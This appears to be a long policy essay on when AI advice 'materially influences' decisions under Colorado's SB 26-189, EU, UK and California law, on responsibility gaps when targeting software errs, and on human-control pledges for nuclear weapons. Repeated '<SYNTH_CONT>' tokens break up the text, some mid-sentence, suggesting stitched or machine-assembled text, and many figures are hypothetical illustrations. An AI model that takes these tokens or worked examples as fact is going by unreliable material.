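Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's job, education, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. To meet that test, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. The test doesn't depend on the decision-maker's diligence. Trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

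The verbs in Colorado's law closely match the ways advice can settle a choice. A shortlist constrains, an ordered list ranks, and a mark recommends. Colorado also treats human review differently from the UK. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the UK's rules on automated decisions, but a Colorado employer whose officer carefully studies every file is still covered if the ranking influenced the choice.

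The law's wording on affecting an outcome leaves room for dispute. If an officer compares all five applicants and would have appointed the same people without the mark, then the mark did not affect the outcome in the ordinary sense. But the law lists recommending as a way of affecting an outcome, which suggests that a recommendation the officer actually used is enough. The stricter reading, that the mark must have changed the result, would require evidence that only an experiment can provide, and would bring back the difficulty the UK and California face. The state's attorney general may issue rules on the phrase, including presumptions and objective indicators. A presumption that a visible ranking affects the outcome would settle most cases. The 2024 law that this one replaces avoided the problem by covering a factor that was merely capable of altering the outcome.

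The law excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A second exclusion covers summaries more generally, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, prediction or other inference that materially influences the result. A system that writes "strong candidate" at the top of a summary should not qualify for exclusion, because it has classified the applicant. Leaving out the applicant's best reference probably would not disqualify a system, provided it adds no assessment of the applicant.

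Lawmakers have a good reason for some such exclusion, since without it a manager who asks a chatbot to translate a letter might have to send a legal notice. But Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that evidence alone can steer a rational person as far as a recommendation can. The exclusion therefore depends on the form of the output, not on its power to change the result. An employer that replaced the mark with five summaries, one noticeably warmer than the rest, might escape the law and still appoint much the same people. The best counter-argument would be that selecting what to praise is itself an "other inference" about the applicant. No court has yet had the chance to consider this argument.

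When a covered decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and know the main factors behind the output. They must also consider available, relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

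The recruitment officer's normal work would fail this standard, because the officer reads summaries instead of applications. But it doesn't have to meet the standard, since the right to a review arises only after a rejection. The company rejects 19,900 people. If 2% of them ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 133 hours, which is manageable when hiring 100 people. By then, though, somebody else has the job. A review is more useful to someone refused a loan, because the bank can still lend the money.

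The ban on defaulting to the software's output also requires proof that reviewers follow it, and the share of rejections they uphold can't show this. The simplest safeguard is to hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a view, although the reviewer will still know that the applicant was rejected.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices that the federal government supervises, or to Colorado health care providers covered by federal privacy rules, except when those providers hire staff.

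The EU's AI Act uses similar words, but to exempt systems. It lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and imposes duties on the companies that supply and use such systems. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or carry out a preparatory task.

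The term "preparatory" is broad enough to cover both shortlisting and summarising, and either can settle a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to treat the credit score as merely preparatory because that would have let the agency avoid Article 22. The AI Act's rule on profiling leads to a similar result. A system that uses personal data to evaluate things like people's work performance or reliability is always high-risk for the listed uses. The recruitment software scores applicants in this way, so it can't qualify for the exemption, though a tool that only condenses CVs might.

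The supplier must assess whether its system qualifies, and document the assessment, before putting the system on the market. This avoids the difficulty that Genicot saw in the SCHUFA test, because the answer doesn't change from one customer to the next. But the supplier can't know how a busy officer will treat the system's summaries two years later. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on new fixed dates, and the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

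### The recruitment officer under each test

The table shows how the tests would probably apply. In the third row, people chose the five applicants, and the software only summarises their files, without giving marks or scores.

| What happens | EU GDPR | UK | California | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software drops 195 applicants | Caught | Caught, except where it applies a simple human rule | Caught | Caught | Caught |
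| Software ranks five and marks one | Depends on reliance | Depends on the officer's review | Depends on the officer's review | Caught | Caught |
| Software only summarises five files | Probably missed | Probably missed | Probably missed | Excluded, unless it draws an influential inference | May be exempt |
| Officer has only three minutes | Evidence of reliance | Evidence against real involvement | Evidence against real involvement | No separate effect | No effect on classification |

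The tests differ least over the 195 applicants per vacancy who never reach the officer's screen. No human considers them, so the officer's care in studying the other five does not affect their outcome. They make up 19,500 of the 20,000 applicants across the 100 vacancies, and the legal disagreement mainly concerns the remaining 500. If an outside supplier scores the applicants and the company relies strongly on those scores, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case could make the supplier a decision-maker too.

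For the 500, a court applying the SCHUFA test would ask whether the absence of a mark led to rejection in almost all cases. The officer appoints five of the 400 unmarked applicants and rejects the other 98.75%. This rate is less damning than the credit figures, because each shortlist has five applicants for one job, and choosing at random would have rejected 80% of the unmarked applicants anyway. A bank can approve every sound applicant, whereas an employer with one vacancy has to turn most of them away. Courts should therefore compare the rejection rate with what it would have been without the mark.

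It is also uncertain whether the CJEU would extend its reasoning to an employer that runs the software itself. In the loan case, the gap in protection arose because one company held the explanation and another refused the loan. An employer that runs its own software holds the explanation and makes the decision, so an applicant could demand the explanation from the employer if the appointment counts as automated. That would depend on whether the officer's three minutes amount to more than a token gesture.

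All five laws are weakest on summaries. An officer who reads five summaries attentively and compares them is involved in the decision by any ordinary standard. Under the ICO's criteria, the reviewer should take the relevant data into account, and the Californian rules require analysis of other relevant information, so an officer who never opens an application might fall short of both. But an employer that buys summarising software will usually say that the summary contains what is relevant, and an applicant would struggle to show otherwise without seeing it.

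Time pressure is only indirectly relevant to these tests. None sets a minimum review time, and none covers an officer who has enough time but fears blame for disagreeing. The ICO's requirement of discretion and authority comes closest, because an officer whose superiors punish every wrong override has less of both in practice than on paper. A regulator could reasonably ask for the company's records of how it treated people who disagreed.

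### Broad and narrow thresholds

The strongest argument for a broad threshold like Colorado's is that a narrow one is easy to evade. An employer can add a person who clicks "reject" and then describe the software as decision support. The ICO's 2026 findings on recruitment suggest that many employers do this without intending to evade the law. Its draft impact assessment from May also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. With a broad test, a regulator can look at the software's output and how the company used it, instead of reconstructing what the human reviewer was thinking.

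A broad test also covers software that influences a decision without controlling it. If an officer would appoint the candidate with the software's highest mark for 70 vacancies without seeing the marks, and for 95 after seeing them, the marks have changed at least 25 appointments, even though the officer was involved in every one. The people who lost those jobs have good reason to want to know how the software marked them, but under a test of human involvement they may get no information.

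Supporters of a narrow threshold can reply that nearly every large employer, bank and university ranks or scores people. If all of them have to give notice, applicants will see the same notice everywhere and learn little from it. Colorado allows a company to post a prominent public notice, for instance through a link, which costs the company little but is easy to ignore. The individual explanation after a rejection is more useful but costs more. Heavy duties could also discourage companies from using advice that improves decisions, or lead them to rely on unaided managers whose prejudices leave no record.

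A narrow threshold can also encourage real human review. An employer that can avoid the rules on automated decisions by giving officers time, training and authority has a reason to do so. Colorado's definition covers the employer either way, so it gives no such reason. This argument works only if regulators check, because pretending to review costs much less than reviewing. If inspections are occasional and the test depends on the officer's state of mind, many employers would probably pretend.

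How low the threshold should be depends largely on the legal consequences of crossing it. A low threshold suits notices, explanations and chances to correct wrong data, because these are worth having even when a human made most of the choice. A prohibition is much harder to justify for a ranking that an attentive officer considered and often rejected. Colorado sensibly combines a low threshold with fairly light duties. The SCHUFA judgment lowered the threshold for a rule that still prohibits, so whether the prohibition covers a company that sells scores depends on how heavily each customer relies on the score, which the company can't observe. The UK combines a high threshold with light duties, so people whose cases a human reviewed under strong influence from the software get none of the special safeguards, even though providing an explanation would take the employer little effort.

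Light duties would also make it easier for the law to cover AI summaries. Lawmakers could exempt translation and filing but require an employer that relies on AI summaries to keep both the summary and the original application. The employer would have to show both to a rejected applicant who asks, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice that the summary left out their best reference.

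## Who is answerable when the advice is wrong

A rejected applicant who sees both the summary and the original application may be able to prove that the software left something out. It is harder to say who should answer for the omission, and the question matters most when wrong advice costs lives. Suppose the officer now approves air strikes. The software again picks five of 200 possible targets, marks one and summarises each file, and the officer again has three minutes. The officer approves the marked building, and the strike kills 12 civilians. Any of these errors could be behind it:

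- The building had been a clinic for two years, but an old record still listed it as a barracks.
- The building was a weapons store next to a block of flats. An equally valuable store with no civilians nearby came sixth in the ranking, because an engineer had given too much weight to distance from the airfield. The officer never saw it.
- The building was a command post where the guards' families slept at night. The 20-page file mentioned the families, but the software left them out of its summary.

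The approval log looks the same in each case.

### Cause, blame and liability

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The officer contributed whichever error occurred, because the strike would not have happened without the officer's approval. The clerk who kept the records, the engineer who set the weights, the commander who allowed three minutes and the software all contributed too. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a "gate" and point out that giving someone this role is not enough for effective oversight, which also requires ability, information and authority.

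A person is morally responsible when it would be fair to blame them. That depends on what they knew or should have found out, and on what else they could have done. The officer could have refused the strike but could not have discovered the isolated weapons store from that screen.

Legal responsibility covers the consequences a legal system attaches to an act, such as punishment or a duty to pay compensation. It can exist without anyone deserving blame. For example, a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no court could convict an individual soldier. Someone can also deserve blame without facing legal consequences, as when an engineer's carelessness contributes to a death but no court has jurisdiction over the engineer.

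An accountability gap exists when a choice causes harm and no one can fairly or practically be held answerable for that choice. It can be practical to hold one person answerable but fairer to hold another. The officer is easy to identify and punish, but might have had the least chance of preventing the deaths.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. To have control, people must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives. The operating instructions for an ordinary machine give the user control by describing how it will behave. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house with a normal candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

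Machines that learn break this arrangement. The programmer of a neural network does not specify what it learns and cannot read it off the network's weights. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings the programmer never saw. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted.

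The user often can't step in either, because the machine has better information or works too fast. Matthias adds that if a human expert were available to check every result, nobody would need the machine. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control, and Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines. The result is harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

This argument fits some of the officer's errors better than others. Machine learning played no part when the clerk left the old record in place, and a person chose the weight that pushed the isolated store down to sixth. The argument fits the summary best, because nobody decided to omit the families or could have predicted that this summary would omit them. But the developer could have measured how often summaries leave out civilians. Matthias thinks such figures don't solve the problem, since a statistic doesn't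 rule out an error in a particular case. That seems too strict, because we blame a surgeon who operates when the risk is unreasonable, even though the surgeon can't predict which patients will die.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. We owe our enemies that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers the candidates:

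1. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong target, or if it learned to make choices they could not foresee.
2. The commander ordered the mission, but that order did not determine the machine's choice of target. The more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
3. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer.

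Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow says that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it returns when the human depends on a machine's judgement. His example is a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that software has already sorted into friend and foe. The officer is in much the same position. But the software advising the officer has no aims of its own, and Sparrow accepts that when something has little autonomy, responsibility falls on whoever put it in place. If there is a gap in responsibility in the officer's case, it comes from the officer's ignorance rather than the machine's autonomy.

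### The people who chose to rely on the software

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when people know they are ignorant. The officer knew that three minutes was too short to read a file, and the commander knew that the officer had three minutes. Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap say that we can judge people for relying on a system even if they could not foresee its particular mistake.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing out that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that armies already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional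 wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to people who design, buy and test software. An engineer who followed sound procedures would then be judged differently from one who ignored a known fault.

Suppose tests showed that 2% of the software's summaries omit civilians who appear in the file. A commander who uses it for 1,000 strikes should expect about 20 such omissions. The commander can't know which strikes they will affect, but can decide whether 20 is acceptable, whether to search the full files for words like "family" and "school", and whether three minutes is enough. If nobody ran the tests, the commander can answer for that as well.

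This reply handles all three errors well. The clerk or the clerk's superior answers for the old record. The engineer answers for the weights, and whoever tested them answers for missing the problem. The commander answers for relying on unchecked summaries. Several people may have failed over one death, each expecting someone else to catch the mistake. Each can still be fully to blame for their own failure, just as two guards who both fall asleep are each fully at fault.

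A gap in responsibility remains if everybody acted reasonably. If the records were current, the tests were thorough, and the officer had an hour, but the summary still omitted the families in a way no one had seen before, nobody would be to blame. The same is true of some mistakes by careful human staff. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which nobody can *typically* answer. The objection therefore depends on how often harm occurs without a faulty human choice behind it. When harm involves today's decision-support systems, there is usually a human choice to examine.

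### Blame on the nearest person

Even if several people are responsible, only one of them may get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps because they believed the system held too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter. Early headlines blamed human error. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was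 driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, and she does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. She also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public.

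Her cases suggest that the officer would be blamed most for overlooking information that was easy to reach. The file that mentioned the families was one click away, so people could easily say that the officer should have opened it. If the date of the old record was on the screen, they could also say that the officer should have noticed it. Nobody could point to anything the officer overlooked about the isolated store. Adding more links and warnings to a screen can therefore make its user look guiltier without giving them more time to read.

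In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules meant to protect the public can shift responsibility for a bad system from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. He examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Most research, he notes, finds that people are unable to do the checking these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

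In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Human checking could not make up for that error rate. If investigators received 100 matches, accepted the four correct ones and rejected 95% of the 96 false ones, they would still accept about five false matches, and more than half of the people they pursued would be innocent.

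Green finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin case about sentencing. The state's Supreme Court let judges consider a computed risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some of the sentences judges would otherwise impose.

Green's evidence is from 2021 or earlier, and better software makes fewer errors for people to miss. That weakens the case against using the software, but it doesn't show that the human check works. Under a rule that "an officer approves every strike," the officer would appear to be a safeguard against all three errors, but the officer had no chance of noticing the missing store and only a slim chance of catching the other two.

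### What a commander must do in war

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not ratified it, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law. Attackers must direct attacks only at military targets. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target.

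Article 57 places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl highlights the phrase as one of the few places where this body of law clearly assumes a human decision-maker. Because the phrase covers planners, the officer's approval doesn't relieve the commander who organised the process.

Each of the officer's errors relates to a different duty. The old record relates to the duty to verify targets. Article 57 also says that, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The officer could not make that comparison because the software had removed the safer target, the isolated store. The families matter for proportionality and for timing, since a strike at noon might have spared them.

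Courts and lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of a reasonable military commander. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. A commander who made a sensible decision doesn't become a criminal because new facts emerge later. But the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* points out that good faith also requires considering relevant information that is accessible and usable, and that AI changes how much information meets that description.

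The 20-page file was accessible, but arguably not usable in three minutes. The time limit may be a good excuse if an incoming attack left only three minutes, but it isn't one if the commander chose three minutes to get through more targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking can't use the shortage to excuse a failure to take precautions.

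To verify an AI-generated target, an officer needs separate evidence and time to examine that evidence. With a current photograph, for example, the officer can verify that a building is a barracks without knowing why the software classified it as one. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft therefore exaggerates when it says that an officer who approves such a target "is not verifying anything" because nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its answer.

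Proportionality is harder to check because a camera can't record it. Dorsey worries that software will reduce it to a calculation. Some armed forces already set a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may not need higher-level approval. If that number is five, a strike expected to kill four civilians falls below it, but would still be excessive if the target were a radio mast that the enemy could replace in an hour. Dorsey also warns that a commander who first sees a computed estimate of four deaths may stay close to that number even when new information suggests a higher one.

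Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that such systems are harmless aids. They argue from reports about Israeli operations since October 2023 that software has become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this may limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends the Israeli practice on the grounds that the rules confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering phase, after which other people corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review the attack.

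Even if officers follow those rules, later reviewers will catch an early error, such as the old record, only if they have another source. Legal advisers who read the same file as the officer will apply the law correctly but to the wrong facts, because the file still lists a barracks that no longer exists.

### Why criminal cases are difficult

A state can breach its obligations by failing to take precautions without anyone being guilty of a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. To convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack, prosecutors must show that the person knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who sincerely believed that the clinic was a barracks did not know this.

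Some courts have accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for certain war crimes. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. Recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. This has a perverse result when officers approve AI advice, because an officer who noticed that the record was old and went ahead is easier to convict than one who trusted the software so completely that they had no doubts.

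The commander was further from the strike but may have known more about the risk. A commander who had seen the 2% error rate and allowed three minutes per target knew of a danger, though not of the danger to these 12 people. Military law also holds commanders responsible for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but this applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit a crime, and the officer may not have committed one either if the necessary intent was missing.

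Armies can still discipline people for negligence, and states can still pay compensation, so the gap in criminal law is narrower than the one Matthias and Sparrow describe. But it exists, and greater reliance on software probably widens it.

### Deciding in advance or case by case

Santoro would put most of the human judgement into the design of the system. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. When they see one, they can attack and risk killing civilians, or wait and risk being attacked. He argues that balancing those risks is a matter of policy, which commanders should settle calmly beforehand instead of leaving it to a frightened soldier. If soldiers can recognise a threat from the van's movements, designers can build those cues into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, it is probably too new for the soldier too. People in the field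 should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong and not try to correct each decision.

The argument that a common policy would make decisions more consistent is persuasive. Without one, a soldier might fire at a 20% chance of a threat while another would fire only at 80%, so whether the people in the van live would depend on who was on duty. A common policy also puts responsibility on people who have time to think.

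The other side holds that responsibility for a particular attack requires a judgement about that attack. Dorsey stresses that the law demands a case-by-case assessment of proportionality. A bridge may have great military value while an enemy column is approaching and almost none an hour after it has crossed. Designers can program the software to account for this, but someone still has to decide how much the bridge matters at the time of the attack and whether that justifies the expected deaths. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish controlling a decision from controlling the process that produces decisions. Limits set in advance and later reviews of the logs both act on the process, so neither can stop a strike that is about to happen.

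Suppose a system's designers accept one wrongful strike in 100, and an army carries out 1,000 strikes. The designers can answer for a policy that was expected to produce ten wrongful strikes. But if a family asks why its house was hit, there may be no reason beyond the error rate. Sparrow would consider that inadequate. Santoro could reply that a tired officer's mistaken guess is no better an explanation, and that the family would have preferred the safer system.

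The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Santoro rejects last-minute overrides only by people who have "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer whose drone shows children in the yard has more information than that. It makes sense to settle acceptable risks and required checks in advance and leave the officer the questions that depend on that day's facts, provided the officer has some way of learning them. When the officer has neither time nor a separate source of information, case-by-case approval records who approved the decision but adds little judgement.

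### Names, logs, legal reviews and damages

Naming an accountable person works only if that person can change what they answer for. For the officer's software, an army could name one person each for the target records, the ranking, the summaries and the review time, and give each the power to suspend the software's use. Naming only the officer would create the crumple zone that Elish describes. This is harder when the software belongs to an ally. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, asks what standard should apply to a soldier who has seconds to authorise a recommendation from a coalition partner's tool. The soldier's own army might not be able to inspect the ranking, but it can name whoever agreed to use the tool on those terms.

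A useful log would record the age of the data, the discarded targets, the software version, the full file, the summary, and how long the officer had to decide. Investigators could then tell the three errors apart. A log of the click alone would show only that an officer approved a fatal strike. Someone outside the chain of command also needs to read the logs, because an army may withhold its findings, as the Pentagon did for months after the Minab strike.

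Legal review can catch problems before anyone dies. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. A system that shapes which buildings an army bombs is reasonably part of its method of warfare, even if the army says the software only advises. A single review isn't enough, because tests and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, as Human Rights Watch points out. If a review takes three months and the supplier changes the model every month, the lawyers will always be approving an old version. The army would have to freeze the model or, after each change, retest the functions that matter most.

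Green proposes a broader review for civilian government. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case. Armies can't publish everything about their targeting software, but a parliamentary committee with access to secrets could do a similar job. This would help accountability because senior people would have to sign the decision to rely on the system before any officer could be blamed for an error.

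Making developers pay damages would hold accountable people who are not subject to military discipline. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. This is partly fair, since an army that knowingly accepts a risk should answer for it. But the rule gives a supplier little reason to look for dangers it doesn't know about.

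Strict liability, under which a supplier pays for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, would give the supplier a reason to fix defects. Suppose a system causes five wrongful strikes a year, each doing 10 million dollars of harm, and a fix costing 15 million a year would prevent four of them. If victims can prove negligence in only one case in four, the fix saves the supplier 10 million in compensation, which is less than it costs. Under strict liability, it saves 40 million. The supplier would pass some of the cost on to the army, so the system's price would reflect the danger. Victims would need a court or fund that accepts claims from abroad. Strict liability should not cover the clerk's old record, because the supplier didn't create it. Compensation would also leave Sparrow's demand unmet, because a family can receive the money without ever learning who decided to bomb the house,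 or why.

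## What prohibitions on AI decisions cover and leave out

Compensation and punishment come after the harm, but governments have also tried to ensure in advance that people make certain decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of these commitments are use-based prohibitions, which forbid a particular use of AI but let states possess the technology. A state may build software that sorts warnings, picks targets and drafts war plans, as long as the software doesn't take the forbidden step. How much a commitment restricts therefore depends largely on how it describes that step.

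### Promises between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement, not a treaty, and it defines neither "control" nor "decision".

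Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding in a television interview, using "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him putting the understanding in three ways. He said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

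The first promise covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. If a president orders a bombing campaign, a human has been involved in launching it, so software could then choose and strike each of 1,000 targets by itself without breaking the third promise.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Korean-language report, in which Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for cooperation, doesn't mention them either. The US government does not appear to have published its own text, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed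 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent had just returned from the meeting, so the leaders probably did discuss the subject. But China has not publicly adopted his wording, so it would be hard to hold China to it. Xi had already said at the White House in September that AI development should always be under human control, while Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). That summit did produce an agreement to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

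### What the nuclear powers have said separately

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements of seven nuclear-armed states. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is much wider than the Lima statement because "informing" covers the warnings and briefings that reach a leader before any choice. The Trump administration kept the word in its May 2026 report on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising a human "in the loop" in all cases for both informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

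In its defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a narrower policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The policy doesn't cover how the President reaches a decision, but the phrase "positive human actions" is useful because it means that someone must act before a weapon is launched, and letting a clock run out doesn't count.

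China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Russia's 2026 report on the NPT says human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons".

The Russian wording is the most demanding if taken literally, because a leader who approves whatever the software recommends has not played a decisive role. But Russia does not define "decisive role", and the phrase has no clear definition in international law. In 2024 Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements because they also lacked one.

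On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which doesn't bind states. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which command systems that use AI "remain subject to human control and oversight" and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

### The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva draft

American rules for conventional weapons are more detailed. The main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Its test, quoted in *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS, is whether a system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

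The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy sets requirements but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only advises, such as systems that generate target recommendations or rank a commander's courses of action. The directive therefore does not cover a system that marks one building out of five for an officer's approval.

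In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to be no public report of a new directive.

Diplomats in Geneva have been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms. Their 2025 draft used much the same test as the Pentagon, so it did not cover systems in which a person approves each attack, even if the approval takes one second. The draft also called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, one of the phrases Russia had opposed. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

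### Four ways to organise a nuclear decision

Suppose a country wants AI to help its leader respond to a possible nuclear attack. Engineers could set it up in four ways.

- **Filter on warnings.** Software compares satellite and radar data, discards the alerts it rates as false and passes the rest to officers.
- **Shortlist.** Software works out 300 possible responses and shows the leader five.
- **Marked recommendation.** The leader sees every response that the staff have prepared, and software marks one as best.
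- **Countdown.** Software chooses a response and sends the order after four minutes unless an officer stops it.

The first is close to current practice. Kimball reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by algorithms.

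| Commitment | Filter | Shortlist | Marked recommendation | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Probably allowed | Undetermined | Undetermined | Probably barred |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's words | Undetermined | Undetermined | Allowed | Barred for major actions |
| China, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undetermined |
| Russia, 2026 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Probably barred |
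| United States, 2026 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Barred |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Barred |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, not banned |

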